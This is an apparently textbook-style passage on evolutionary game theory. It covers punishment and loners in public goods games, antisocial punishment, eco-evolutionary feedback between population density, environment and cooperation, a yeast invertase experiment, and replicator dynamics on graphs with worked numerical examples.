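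Many choices may also have been random. If all were, each strategy would make up a third of the total, not far from the 29 percent cooperators, 39 percent defectors and 32 percent loners observed in the last 15 rounds. Purely random choice could not explain the order in which the strategies followed one another, but a tendency to choose the best reply, combined with frequent random choices, could explain both the order and the averages.

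## The public goods game with punishment: two stable outcomes or one

Loners avoid defectors but do nothing to stop them. In laboratory public goods games, many players pay to reduce the earnings of people who did not contribute. Contributions can rise when players have this option, but the punisher bears the cost, while everyone in the group benefits if defectors become rarer, so it is unclear whether punishers can spread or even survive.

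### Who pays for the fines

Hauert and colleagues (2004) add a second stage to the compulsory game. After the group shares the pool, each member can punish those who did not contribute. Each act of punishment reduces the punisher's payoff by α and the target's by β.

Suppose that N = 5, r = 1.5, c = 4, α = 1 and β = 2. A contribution of 4 returns 1.2 to the contributor, a net cost of c(1 − r/N) = 2.8. Let q be the share of the population that punishes and d the share that does not contribute. A non-contributor then pays (N − 1)βq = 8q in fines on average, and a punisher spends (N − 1)αd = 4d on punishing. If A is what a player receives on average from the contributions of others, the payoffs are:

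| Strategy | Contributes | Punishes | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | Yes | A − 2.8 − 4d |
| Cooperator | Yes | No | A − 2.8 |
| Defector | No | No | A − 8q |
| Paradoxical punisher | No | Yes | A − 8q − 4d |

In a group of three punishers, one cooperator and one defector, everyone gets 4.8 from the pool. The defector pays three fines and ends up with −1.2, each punisher ends up with −0.2, and the cooperator ends up with 0.8. The cooperator does best because it contributes to the pool but leaves the punishers to bear the whole cost of deterring defection. Economists call this second-order free riding.

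Punishing lowers a player's payoff by 4d whether or not that player contributes. The ratio of punishers to cooperators therefore falls at the same proportional rate as the ratio of paradoxical punishers to defectors, so the first ratio divided by the second is constant. Each value of this constant defines a surface in the three-dimensional space of possible populations, and a population stays on the surface where it starts. Hauert and colleagues find the same end states on every surface, so we can leave out the paradoxical punishers from here on.

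Without defectors, punishers have nobody to punish and earn the same as cooperators. Every mixture of the two is a rest point. A few defectors who enter such a mixture earn less than its members if their expected fines exceed the net cost of contributing, which requires

q > q* = c(N − r) / [βN(N − 1)].

Here the threshold share of punishers is q* = 2.8/8, or 35 percent. Defectors die out when the share is above this threshold and spread when it is below. In groups of ten the threshold is only 19 percent, because each defector meets more punishers, each of whom imposes a fine.

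### How repeated shocks lead to defection

The line between punishers and cooperators resembles the one between tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, except that failed outbreaks of defection make tit-for-tat more common and punishers rarer. Punishers become rarer because they lose more to defectors than cooperators do.

Suppose a population is 60 percent punishers and 40 percent cooperators, and occasionally 5 percent of its members, drawn evenly from both types, become defectors. Under the replicator equation, the defectors die out the first four times, leaving 57, 54, 49 and 42 percent punishers. The fifth time, the defectors succeed because the punishers' share starts at 40 percent but falls below 35 percent while defectors are still present.

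The way back is much harder. If there are no cooperators, punishers earn more than defectors only when

q > [c(1 − r/N) + (N − 1)α] / [(N − 1)(α + β)],

which is 57 percent in the example. A few punishers in a population of defectors have to punish nearly everyone they meet, and their fines are spread over so many defectors that they hardly matter. So although a population of punishers resists any small group of defectors, Hauert and colleagues conclude that random shocks eventually lead to defection and that it then lasts.

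### A small effect of reputation

The result changes if players sometimes know whether their co-players punish. Suppose that a contributor who learns that no co-player punishes will withhold the contribution with probability 0.2. This hurts cooperators but never punishers, since anyone in a group with a punisher has a reason to contribute.

Consider a population without defectors in which a share x are cooperators. Each of a cooperator's four co-players normally provides 1.2, but withholds it with probability 0.2 if the other three are also cooperators, which has probability x³. Punishers therefore earn

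4 × 1.2 × 0.2 × x³ = 0.96x³

more than cooperators. This is only 0.12 when the population is evenly split, but it is enough to turn the line of rest points into a path towards all punishers. After a failed outbreak, the population now recovers its punishers, provided that the next outbreak does not come too soon. (The recovery slows down a great deal near the end. With 10 percent cooperators, the punishers' lead is about 0.001.)

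The game is now bistable. Almost every starting point leads either to all punishers or to all defectors, and the boundary between these two outcomes passes through an unstable equilibrium with 33.6 percent punishers, 59.8 percent cooperators and 6.6 percent defectors. In numerical simulations, Hauert and colleagues found that many starting points can lead to all punishers even if contributors very seldom take advantage of an absence of punishers. The reverse assumption, that defectors sometimes contribute when they notice a punisher, has a weaker effect.

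### Replicator equation, imitate the better and best reply

In the two-strategy games, these three rules always led a large population to the same end state, but here they do not. The table shows the share of all starting mixtures of punishers, cooperators and defectors that leads to a population without defectors, for the payoffs in the example.

| Update rule | Without reputation | With reputation |
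|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation | 23%, until shocks intervene | More than 23% |
| Imitate the better | None | Between the other two |
| Best reply | None | About 14% |

Under the replicator equation, cooperators replace punishers at a speed that depends on the payoff difference, 4d. As defectors die out, this difference vanishes and the replacement stops, often while enough punishers are left. Under "imitate the better", punishers keep switching to cooperation at full speed even when defectors are so rare that punishing them barely lowers a punisher's payoff. Under best reply, nobody becomes a punisher while a single defector remains. Under either of these two rules, the punishers' share falls below 35 percent, and the few remaining defectors then take over.

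Reputation gives punishers an advantage when defectors are rare, so both outcomes become possible under all three rules. Hauert and colleagues find that the range of starting points that lead to an all-punisher population is widest under the replicator equation and narrowest under best reply. The finding that punishment can sustain cooperation is thus fairly robust with reputation, but without reputation it depends on imitation that weakens as payoff differences shrink.

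### Loners in an infinite population

None of this explains how punishers could become common. James Fowler proposed in 2005 that loners make it possible. In his model, punishers first spread among loners and then take over permanently. Hauert and colleagues objected in 2007 that the model lets a single contributor play the public goods game alone. They also objected that its punishers penalise cooperators for not punishing even when there are no defectors, a situation in which nobody could tell a cooperator from a punisher.

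Hannelore Brandt, Christoph Hauert and Karl Sigmund had corrected these assumptions in 2006, in *Punishing and abstaining for public goods*, and found two possible outcomes. The population can settle at a mixture of punishers and cooperators, or it can lose its punishers and keep cycling between cooperation, defection and staying out. Rare punishers cannot spread in the cycling population because they earn less than cooperators whenever defectors are present.

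Traulsen and Hauert consider the replicator equation unsuitable for drawing a clear conclusion here, because the outcome depends on the starting point and the model is structurally unstable. Small changes to the model can break up both the line of rest points and the closed orbits.

### Loners in a finite population

In a finite population, the question has a definite answer if mutations are rare and imitation is strong. To find it, we only need to know which mutants can take over each uniform population.

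| Everyone is a | Mutants that can take over | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Defector | 1 |
| | Punisher | 1/Z |
| Defector | Loner | 1 |
| Loner | Cooperator | 1/2 |
| | Punisher | 1/2 |
| Punisher | Cooperator | 1/Z |

Cooperators and punishers replace each other only by neutral drift, so a single mutant of either type takes over a population of the other with probability 1/Z. The other probabilities are the same as in the game without punishers, and a punisher among loners does as well as a cooperator.

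Every type of mutant is equally likely, so in the long run the entries into each state must balance the exits. The population enters full defection only from full cooperation and leaves it with the same probability, 1, so the two states have equal shares of the time. Call this share a. The all-loner state is entered from defection with probability 1 and left with probability 1/2 + 1/2, so its share is also a. The punisher state gains a/2 from loners and a/Z from cooperators, and loses its own share divided by Z. It therefore holds

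a(Z/2 + 1)

of the time. All four shares add up to 1, which gives a = 2/(Z + 8) and

share of punishers = (Z + 2)/(Z + 8).

With Z = 92, the population consists of punishers 94 percent of the time and of each of the other types 2 percent of the time. With Z = 1,000, the punishers' share is 99.4 percent. The formula gives the same shares for any payoffs that preserve which types beat which.

The population consists of loners only 2 percent of the time at Z = 92, but punishers depend on them. A population of loners has no defectors to punish, so a punisher is as likely to take over as a cooperator. Half of the departures from the all-loner state lead to punishers, who then stay for a long time because only drift can replace them. In the compulsory game, drift replaces punishers with cooperators, and defectors then replace the cooperators. The population stays there because a single contributor,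 punishing or not, cannot spread among defectors.

This fresh start cannot happen in an infinite population, because no strategy ever disappears completely. Rare punishers always have some defectors to punish, so they fall behind the cooperators who spread alongside them.

How long punishers last depends on the strength of selection. In 2007, Hauert and colleagues added punishers to the Moran process that they used for the optional game (Z = 100 and moderate selection), with a fine of 1 and a cost of 0.3 per fine:

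| Game | Punishers | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional, no punishment | – | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| Optional, punishers fine defectors | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| Optional, punishers also fine loners | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% |
| Compulsory, punishers fine defectors | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |

The 72 percent in the second row is below the 94 percent that the formula gives for Z = 100, mainly because a punisher now takes over a population of loners with a probability of 0.07 instead of 0.5. Fining loners as well leads to less cooperation, because the first punisher then has to fine almost everybody, which lowers this probability to 0.005. Fining cooperators who fail to punish makes hardly any difference, because cooperators, punishers and defectors are rarely all present at once.

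Traulsen and Hauert derive their result for mutation rates far below 1/Z², which is about one in 8,500 for Z = 92. Simulations by Hauert and colleagues suggest that the approximation still works at rates around 1/Z, and that punishers also prevail in the optional game when mutation is frequent. In the compulsory game they prevail only when mutation is very frequent. Hauert and colleagues explain this by the steady supply of defectors, which keeps the punishers active. Defectors wear punishers down in the model with shocks, but here frequent mutation also keeps turning other types back into punishers.

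*Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024) examines a game in which players can fund a sanctioning institution instead of punishing others themselves. For some payoffs, random fluctuations in a finite population help contributors who do not fund the institution take over, even if their initial share is tiny and the population is very large.

Hauert and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach as evidence that people accept punishment voluntarily. Players could choose between a public goods game with punishment and one without, and they came to prefer the game with punishment, although most needed a few rounds to do so. This fits the idea that contributors feel safer where defectors face fines. However, the players chose between two games, so the experiment does not test whether a period of staying out allows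 punishers to become established.

### Punishment of cooperators

In these models only contributors punish, and they never punish one another. In some experiments, however, players who did not contribute paid to punish those who did, which researchers call antisocial punishment. David Rand and Martin Nowak showed in 2011 that cooperation collapses in the optional game if the model allows antisocial punishment. In their model, each player contributes, defects or stays out, and chooses separately whether to punish contributors, defectors and loners, which gives 3 × 2³ = 24 strategies instead of four.

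A calculation for two players shows why antisocial punishment is so damaging. Armao (2009), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics, Cooperation, and Costly Punishment*, adds a punishment stage to the donation game. Cooperators who punish defectors then take over from defectors who never punish if their initial share is above (α + c)/(α + β). With c = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 3, this is 43 percent, and a larger fine lowers it further. If the defectors also punish cooperators on the same terms, the threshold becomes

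1/2 + c/[2(α + β)],

or 64 percent. Both sides now pay for punishing and suffer fines when they meet, so these losses cancel at equal numbers and only the cost of cooperating remains. No fine, however large, can bring the threshold below one half. Armao's analysis of the wider game, under two models of selection in infinite populations, likewise finds that selection no longer favours cooperation once defectors can punish cooperators.

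The main reply, García and Traulsen's *Leaving the loners alone* (2012), studies antisocial punishment in a model where loners neither punish nor get punished. This leaves nine strategies: four kinds of contributor, four kinds of defector, and loners. Their 2025 article, *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, compares the original four strategies, these nine, and the set of 24 in a population of 100. Under strong selection, the nine strategies produce as much cooperation as the original four, and cooperation collapses only with the set of 24.

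In a population of defectors who punish loners, with a fine of 1 and s = 1, a loner fined by all four co-players ends up with 1 − 4 = −3. The defectors lose almost nothing on average because they rarely meet a loner. Loners can therefore no longer replace defectors, and the population stays in defection. Antisocial punishment of contributors does not have this effect, since a population of defectors has no contributors to punish.

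Whether loners should be open to punishment depends on the situation. García and Traulsen give the example of a group hunt. A loner who stayed away cannot see who made an effort, so has no basis for punishing the hunters. It is less clear that the hunters would leave the loner unpunished, especially in a village where everyone has to live together afterwards. Rand and Nowak's result may be the better guide in such a village.

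García and Traulsen also concede that the original set of four strategies was biased. Two of the four contribute, so cooperation would reach 50 percent even if payoffs had no influence. It would reach 44 percent in the set of nine and 33 percent in the set of 24. These differences are too small to explain a collapse of cooperation under strong selection, but they matter when selection is weak.

Other replies model punishment differently. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) allows all possible strategies and finds that individuals can evolve to coordinate their punishment, although antisocial and opportunistic behaviour limits how long this coordination lasts. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (Salahshour, 2021) treats the resources for punishment as a second public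 good and finds that punishment of defectors can evolve without loners or any other mechanism that favours cooperation.

Antisocial punishers also have free riders, because defectors who punish nobody benefit from the punishment without giving up any payoff to carry it out. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017) reports that this free riding can prevent antisocial punishment from undermining cooperation when players interact only with their neighbours, if contributions are productive enough for cooperators to survive in that setting without any punishment.

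## Public goods when the population can grow and shrink

In the optional game, loners keep groups small, and small groups favour cooperators. Groups are also small where a population is sparse, even if everyone is willing to play. The replicator equation can't capture this, because it tracks only the shares of the strategies, not the number of individuals. In a model that tracks both, payoffs change the size of the population, which in turn affects which strategy earns more.

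### The ecological public goods game

Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli (2006), in *Evolutionary games and population dynamics*, treat payoffs from the public goods game as birth rates. Suppose a habitat has a fixed number of places, each with room for one individual. Cooperators occupy a proportion x of the places and defectors a proportion y, and the remaining proportion z is empty. (In this section z stands for empty space, not loners.) A group forms from N randomly chosen places, so it has fewer than N members if any are empty. An individual with no co-players neither contributes nor receives anything.

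Every newborn needs an empty place, so births are proportional to z. Both types have the same baseline birth rate B and the same death rate d. If f and g are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, then

dx/dt = x[z(f + B) − d] and dy/dt = y[z(g + B) − d].

Empty places reduce group size exactly as loners do. With c = 1, defectors therefore earn F(z) more than cooperators, where F is the function from the optional game. If p is again the share of cooperators among those who can play, here the whole population, the equations become

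dp/dt = −zp(1 − p)F(z),

dz/dt = (1 − z){d − z[B + (r − 1)p(1 − z^(N−1))]}.

The expression in square brackets is the baseline birth rate plus the average payoff, so the amount of empty space grows when deaths outnumber births. Hauert, Wakano and Doebeli (2008) point out in *Ecological public goods games* that the model reduces to the replicator equation if the death rate adjusts to keep the density constant. F(z) then never changes sign, and the same type keeps increasing relative to the other.

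With N = 8, r = 3, B = 1 and d = 1.2, a population of only defectors dies out because its birth rate can't exceed 1, which is below the death rate of 1.2. A population of only cooperators fills 60 percent of the places, but only if it starts with more than about 1.7 percent of them. Below that density, cooperators seldom find anyone to play with, and they die out too. Ecologists call this kind of disadvantage at low density an Allee effect.

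When both types are present, the density determines which of them earns more:

| Density | Average group size | Who earns more |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.2 | Defectors, by 0.38 |
| 31% | 3.2 | Neither |
| 15% | 2.1 | Cooperators, by 0.18 |

When a few defectors enter a dense population of cooperators, they spread and the average payoff falls. Births no longer make up for deaths, so the population thins out and groups shrink. Once most groups have fewer than three members, cooperators outgrow defectors, as they do in the optional game when loners are common. Payoffs and births then recover, the population grows, and the larger groups give defectors the advantage again.

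### From extinction to coexistence as r rises

With r = 3, this feedback brings the population to rest at a density of 31 percent, with 40 percent of it cooperators. At other values of r, the population may not reach such a rest point, or may not have one. The table lists the thresholds that Hauert and colleagues calculated for N = 8, B = 1 and d = 1.2, and gives an example from each range.

| Range of r | Example: rest point with both types | Outcome |
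|---|---|---|
| Below 2.077 | None | Extinction |
| 2.077 to 2.166 | r = 2.1: density 5%, 83% cooperators | Extinction |
| 2.166 to 2.366 | r = 2.3: density 12%, 47% cooperators | Extinction, after growing oscillations if the start is near the rest point |
| 2.366 to 3.52 | r = 3: density 31%, 40% cooperators | Coexistence, after shrinking oscillations |
| 3.52 to 6.530 | r = 5: density 62%, 54% cooperators | Coexistence, without oscillations near the rest point |
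| Above 6.530 | None | Cooperators only (density 83% at r = 7) |

The last three outcomes occur only if the population starts out dense enough and without too many defectors. Otherwise it dies out whatever the value of r, because at very low density the birth rate is close to B, which is below d.

The mixed rest point appears at 2.077 and disappears at 6.530, in both cases by merging with a rest point that has only cooperators (a transcritical bifurcation). At 2.366 it undergoes a Hopf bifurcation, where oscillations around it switch from growing to shrinking. A Hopf bifurcation usually comes with a limit cycle. If the bifurcation is supercritical, the cycle is stable and exists just below the threshold, so cooperators and defectors can oscillate forever. If it is subcritical, the cycle is unstable and exists just above the threshold, where it separates the populations that settle down from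 those that die out.

In the numerical calculations, the bifurcation is always subcritical when B = 1, so the table has no row for lasting oscillations. They require a lower baseline birth rate. With B = 0, the Hopf bifurcation occurs at

r = N(N^(1/(N−1)) − 1),

which is 2.767 for N = 8, and it is supercritical for groups of up to eight. In a correction to their 2006 paper, Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli show a stable cycle for N = 8, d = 0.5 and r = 2.76. As r falls further, the cycle quickly widens and then vanishes, and the population dies out. For N = 12 and r = 3.05, a stable cycle even surrounds a stable rest point, with an unstable cycle between them.

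These lasting oscillations are a doubtful prediction about real populations. With B = 0, a few cooperators among many defectors would have a negative birth rate. B must be at least 1 − r/N to prevent this, and at that minimum, Hauert and colleagues find only subcritical bifurcations for groups of seven or more. In an online tutorial on the model, *Evolutionary Games and Population Dynamics*, Hauert (2006) also acknowledges that the cycles may have little biological relevance because they occur in a tiny range of r. Stable coexistence occurs over a far wider range.

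If B is larger than d, defectors can survive alone and the population never dies out. With B = 1 and d = 0.8, defectors on their own leave 80 percent of the places empty. Rare cooperators can spread among them if F(0.8) is negative, which requires r > 2.546. The two types coexist from any mixed start when r is between 2.546 and 7.098, and cooperators take over when r is higher. In the compulsory game with full groups of eight, cooperators would need r > 8 to spread.

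### Why the feedback fails in pairs

For N = 2 the payoff gap between defectors and cooperators simplifies to

F(z) = (1 − z)(1 − r/2).

A lower density shrinks the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors but can't change its sign. Individuals find a partner less often in a sparse population, but every game still has exactly two players. If the multiplication factor r is below 2, cooperators lose at every density, and the population dies out unless defectors can survive alone. If r is above 2, defectors disappear. Hauert concludes that the feedback cannot operate in a pairwise prisoner's dilemma.

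Density can still matter in pairwise games if it affects who meets whom. Zhang and Hui (2011), in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, find that cooperators can invade only if they meet one another more often than by chance. A harsh environment with high mortality helps them invade because players in a sparse population are more closely related.

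### Chance in populations of changing size

The equations above describe populations so large that chance has no effect. *Public goods games in populations with fluctuating size* (McAvoy, Fraiman and colleagues, 2017) models finite populations in which each individual has a random number of offspring, with an average that depends on its payoff. The whole population shares a single pool, so defectors always have more offspring on average than cooperators, even when population density falls.

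In one set of simulations, cooperators gave up 10 percent of their expected offspring and r was 2. A population of only defectors slowly died out, while a population of only cooperators could grow to about 900. Each run started with five cooperators and five defectors. In about 15 percent of runs, the defectors died out first, and the cooperators then multiplied and were still there after a billion generations. In the other runs, the whole population soon went extinct. Without chance, extinction would be the only outcome, because defectors would always replace cooperators and then dwindle.

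A population collapse caused by defectors can help cooperation recover. In *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017) report this for engineered bacteria that need a shared compound to survive a lethal stress. The effect depends on spatial constraints and on how essential the compound is.

Mutation gives cooperators another way to persist, since it keeps replacing those that defectors displace. McAvoy and colleagues simulated a population with r = 2 and a mutation probability of 1 percent, in which defectors could survive alone:

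| Offspring a cooperator gives up | Cooperators | Defectors | Cooperators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500 | 2,500 | 50% |
| 0.2% | 4,287 | 5,219 | 45% |
| 1% | 5,806 | 13,890 | 29% |

A cooperator that gives up more offspring also contributes more to the pool, so the population grows. Selection therefore more than doubles the number of cooperators while cutting their share from 50 to 29 percent. This can't happen in a population of fixed size, where the number and share of cooperators always rise or fall together.

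Where defectors could not survive alone, populations soon died out if cooperators gave up nothing or 0.2 percent. When cooperators gave up 1 percent, the populations persisted, with about 1,500 cooperators and 3,500 defectors. Every population in this model eventually dies out, but the expected time to extinction grows at least exponentially with the population size the environment can support.

### Feedback through a shared resource

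Behaviour can also change payoffs by changing the environment, even if the population size stays constant. Brown and Taddei (2007), in *The Durability of Public Goods Changes the Dynamics and Nature of Social Dilemmas*, model goods that outlast their producers, so payoffs depend on past as well as present cooperators. Cooperation can then rise temporarily in a prisoner's dilemma.

Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, add an environment whose quality n runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (rich). Cooperators improve it and defectors degrade it:

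dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f − g),

dn/dt = εn(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)].

Here x is again the cooperators' share of the population, ε is the speed of environmental change, and θ is how fast cooperators improve the environment relative to how fast defectors degrade it. The payoffs in f and g are a weighted average of two payoff tables, one for each extreme of n. Defection strictly dominates in a rich environment, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation strictly dominates in a depleted one. Defectors therefore take over while the environment is rich and degrade it, and cooperators then take over and restore it.

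Whether the swings grow or shrink depends on four incentives. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, describe them as incentives to lead a change when everyone else still behaves the old way, and to follow one when everyone else has switched. The table gives them for two examples from Weitz and colleagues.

| Gain from switching | Growing swings | Steady state |
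|---|---|---|
| To cooperation in a depleted environment, as leader | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| To defection in a rich environment, as leader | 0.5 | 3 |
| To cooperation in a depleted environment, as follower | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| To defection in a rich environment, as follower | 0.25 | 1 |
| Product of the leaders' gains | 0.125 | 2.85 |
| Product of the followers' gains | 0.375 | 1.5 |

The swings grow if the followers' product is larger than the leaders' product and shrink if it is smaller. If a few cooperators are added at the rest point with both types present, and n is held constant, the payoff gap f − g changes in proportion to the followers' product minus the leaders' product. When this difference is positive, the extra cooperators make cooperation more attractive and the population moves further from the rest point, whereas a negative difference makes cooperation less attractive and the population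 returns. Neither ε nor θ affects the sign of this difference.

With θ = 2, one third of the population cooperates at the rest point in both examples. In the second example, the population settles there, with the environment at about 40 percent of its best quality. In the first, the population moves towards a heteroclinic cycle, passing close to the four extreme states in turn and staying longer near each one every time. Weitz and colleagues call this an oscillating tragedy of the commons. If the two products are equal, the orbits are closed, as in the optional game. That happens when the payoffs in a depleted environment are the same as in a rich one but with the two strategies swapped.

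Whether a depleted environment recovers depends on how much players gain by cooperating there while others defect. If they gain nothing, the environment ends up depleted from every starting mix of cooperators and defectors, even if cooperating would earn a higher payoff than defecting once others cooperated.

Tilman and colleagues find that speed does matter if the environment also changes by itself, as when fish stocks regrow or pollution decays. For a decaying pollutant they use, in its simplest form,

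dn/dt = ε(x − n),

where x is the share of people who pollute less. The environment now moves towards the quality that current behaviour supports, and this damps the swings. Cycles require the same inequality between the products and also a slow enough environment. In one of their examples, the leaders gain 1 from switching to low pollution and 2 from switching to high, and the followers gain 3 and 1. The rest point has 58 percent low polluters, and it is unstable only if ε is below about 0.065. The population then settles into a limit cycle of constant size. *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* points the same way: this 2024 study finds that oscillations give way to an equilibrium when local resources update fast enough.

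The simplest model of harvesting never cycles at any speed. Each harvester's profit depends on the stock and the harvester's own effort, but not directly on what others are doing, so leaders and followers gain the same and the two products are equal. Tilman and colleagues did find cycles when a harvesting method becomes more efficient as more people use it, because this raises the followers' gains. The update rule can also matter. *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics* (2022) reports limit cycles when imitation is nonlinear.

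### Tracking density and cooperation in yeast

In *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics Determines the Fate of Social Microbial Populations*, Sanchez and Gore (2013) tracked density and the share of cooperators together in baker's yeast growing on sucrose. The cooperators are again the cells that produce invertase, and the defectors are the cells that don't. Producers keep about 1 percent of the sugar they release, which lets them outgrow non-producers in a sparse culture but not in a dense one, where sugar is plentiful.

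The two strains carried fluorescent proteins of different colours, so the researchers could count each type. Each day they let the cultures grow for 23.5 hours, then diluted them 667-fold into fresh medium. Earlier experiments had reset the density at the start of each growth cycle, so one day's growth did not affect the next day's starting density.

Sanchez and Gore started 60 cultures with different densities and shares of producers and followed them for five days, or about 50 generations. Cultures that started dense enough spiralled towards an equilibrium with 57,800 cells per microlitre, of which 8.6 percent were producers. Sparser ones died out even though the producers' share was rising. Another 60 cultures, started near the equilibrium and followed for eight days, also spiralled. The spirals match the shrinking oscillations of the ecological public goods game, but density in the cultures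 changes how much sugar is available rather than how many players share a pool.

Cultures of producers alone settled at 59,600 cells per microlitre, only 3 percent more than the mixed ones. The difference appeared when conditions worsened:

| Dilution | Producers only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000-fold for one day, then 667-fold again | 6 of 6 survived | 0 of 6 survived |
| From 667-fold to 1,739-fold at once | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
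| From 667-fold to 1,333-fold, then 1,739-fold ten days later | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

With so few producers, a sudden dilution leaves too little enzyme for the culture to recover. A slower change leaves time for the feedback to increase the share of producers. The culture thins out after the first step, producers gain on non-producers, and by the second step there are enough producers to keep the culture alive.

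## Both games on networks and in groups that are not random

The benefit b, which cancels out when everyone meets at random, starts to matter once cooperators meet one another more often than by chance.

### Meeting one's own type more often

Suppose that in the donation game an individual's partner has the same strategy with probability a, and is a random member of the population otherwise. A cooperator then meets a cooperator with probability a + (1 − a)x, and a defector does so with probability (1 − a)x. The two probabilities differ by a whatever the value of x, so

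f − g = ab − c and dx/dt = (ab − c)x(1 − x).

Cooperators take over from any mixed starting population if ab > c and vanish if ab < c. With b = 3 and c = 1, they take over only if a exceeds 1/3. At a = 0.4, the payoff gap ab − c is 0.2, and cooperators rise from 10 to 90 percent of the population in about 22 time units. Every monotone imitation rule leads to the same end state as long as individuals copy from the whole population, because the payoff gap never changes sign.

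If partners are alike because they are relatives, a is their genetic relatedness and ab > c is Hamilton's rule, the condition under which kin selection favours helping. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak (2006) lists five mechanisms that can support cooperation: kin selection, networks, competition between groups, direct reciprocity and indirect reciprocity.

In the public goods game, a cooperator now has (N − 1)a more contributing co-players than a defector, and cooperators spread if

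r > N/[1 + (N − 1)a].

For groups of five, a = 0.25 halves the threshold from 5 to 2.5.

With general payoffs, assortment can also let cooperators and defectors coexist. If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, rare cooperators spread when aR + (1 − a)S > P, i.e. a > 1/3, but a population of cooperators resists rare defectors only when R > (1 − a)T + aP, i.e. a > 1/2. At a = 0.4 the population settles at one third cooperators.

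### The replicator equation on graphs

A network produces assortment without anyone choosing partners, because offspring and imitators end up next to the individuals they copy. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, study a very large network in which everyone has k neighbours, plays with all of them and adds up the payoffs. They compare three update rules:

- **Birth-death:** an individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour.
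- **Death-birth:** a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their fitness.
- **Imitation:** a random individual keeps its strategy or takes over a neighbour's, in proportion to the fitness of everyone involved, itself included.

To see how much assortment this creates, trace the strategies of two neighbours back to the individuals they came from. Under weak selection the copying is almost random, so each line of descent wanders over the network. If the network has no short loops, each step back brings the two lines one link closer with probability 1/k and takes them one link further apart otherwise. Let p be the probability that lines one link apart ever meet. They can meet at once, or move to two links apart and then close the distance one link at a time, so

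p = 1/k + p²(k − 1)/k,

which gives p = 1/(k − 1). Lines that meet carry the same strategy, and lines that never meet are independent. The network therefore works like assortment with a = 1/(k − 1), the value that Ohtsuki and Nowak also find.

With k = 3, b = 4 and c = 1, a is 1/2, so ab is 2, which is twice the cost. Cooperators should therefore spread according to the rule for assortment, but on the network they spread under only one of the three update rules.

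Ohtsuki and Nowak show that the shares follow an ordinary replicator equation with a corrected payoff table. The correction M raises a cooperator's payoff against a defector from S to S + M and lowers a defector's payoff against a cooperator from T to T − M. Payoffs between two players of the same type don't change.

| Update rule | Correction M |
|---|---|
| Birth-death | (R − P + S − T)/(k − 2) |
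| Death-birth | [(k + 1)(R − P) + S − T]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)] |
| Imitation | [(k + 3)(R − P) + 3(S − T)]/[(k + 3)(k − 2)] |

R − P measures how much better cooperators do among themselves than defectors do, and S − T measures how a cooperator fares against a defector next to it. Birth-death updating weights the two equally. With three neighbours, R − P counts four times as much under death-birth updating and twice as much under imitation. As k grows, all three corrections shrink to zero and the well-mixed result returns. (For more than two strategies, the same formulas apply to each pair.)

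In the example, R = 3, S = −1, T = 4 and P = 0:

| | M | Cooperator against defector | Defector against cooperator | f − g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 0 | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| Birth-death | −2 | −3 | 6 | −3 |
| Imitation | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Death-birth | 1.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.75 |

Cooperators spread under death-birth updating if b/c > k and under imitation if b/c > k + 2. Under birth-death updating they decline however large the benefit is. When b/c is between k and k + 2, they therefore spread only under death-birth updating. Fermi imitation of a random neighbour, which this literature calls pairwise comparison, leads to the same equation as birth-death updating.

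The sizes of the gaps do not show relative speeds, because Ohtsuki and Nowak drop a different time factor for each rule. If we restore these factors and count one update per individual per time unit, the coefficients of x(1 − x) are −1.5w, −0.28w and 0.5w respectively. At w = 0.01, cooperators under death-birth updating take about 880 time units to rise from 10 to 90 percent.

### Why the order of birth and death matters

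Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, explain the difference by who competes with whom. Under death-birth updating, a cooperator and a defector next to the same empty place compete to fill it. Because of the clustering, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator than the defector among its other k − 1 neighbours. It therefore receives b more but loses c for each of its k neighbours, so it is ahead if b > kc.

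Under birth-death updating, the competitors are neighbours. The cooperator again has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector has the cooperator next to it. Both therefore receive the same help, but only the cooperator lowers its own payoff by helping.

The lines of descent give the payoffs around a cooperator when cooperators are rare in the whole population, again with k = 3, b = 4 and c = 1:

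| Individual | Chance of being a cooperator | Cooperators among its neighbours | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cooperator | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| A neighbour | 1/2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| A neighbour's neighbour | 1/2 | 1 | 2.5 |

A neighbour's neighbour is the original cooperator one time in three. A cooperator has a higher payoff than the population at large, where payoffs are near zero, but its help gives its neighbours a higher payoff still. Under birth-death updating and pairwise comparison, it competes with those neighbours, and its payoff is 1.5 lower than theirs. Under death-birth updating, it competes with its neighbours' neighbours and has a payoff 0.5 higher. Imitation combines the two comparisons with weights of 2 and k = 3, which gives 2(−1.5) + 3(0.5) = −1.5, so cooperators lose.

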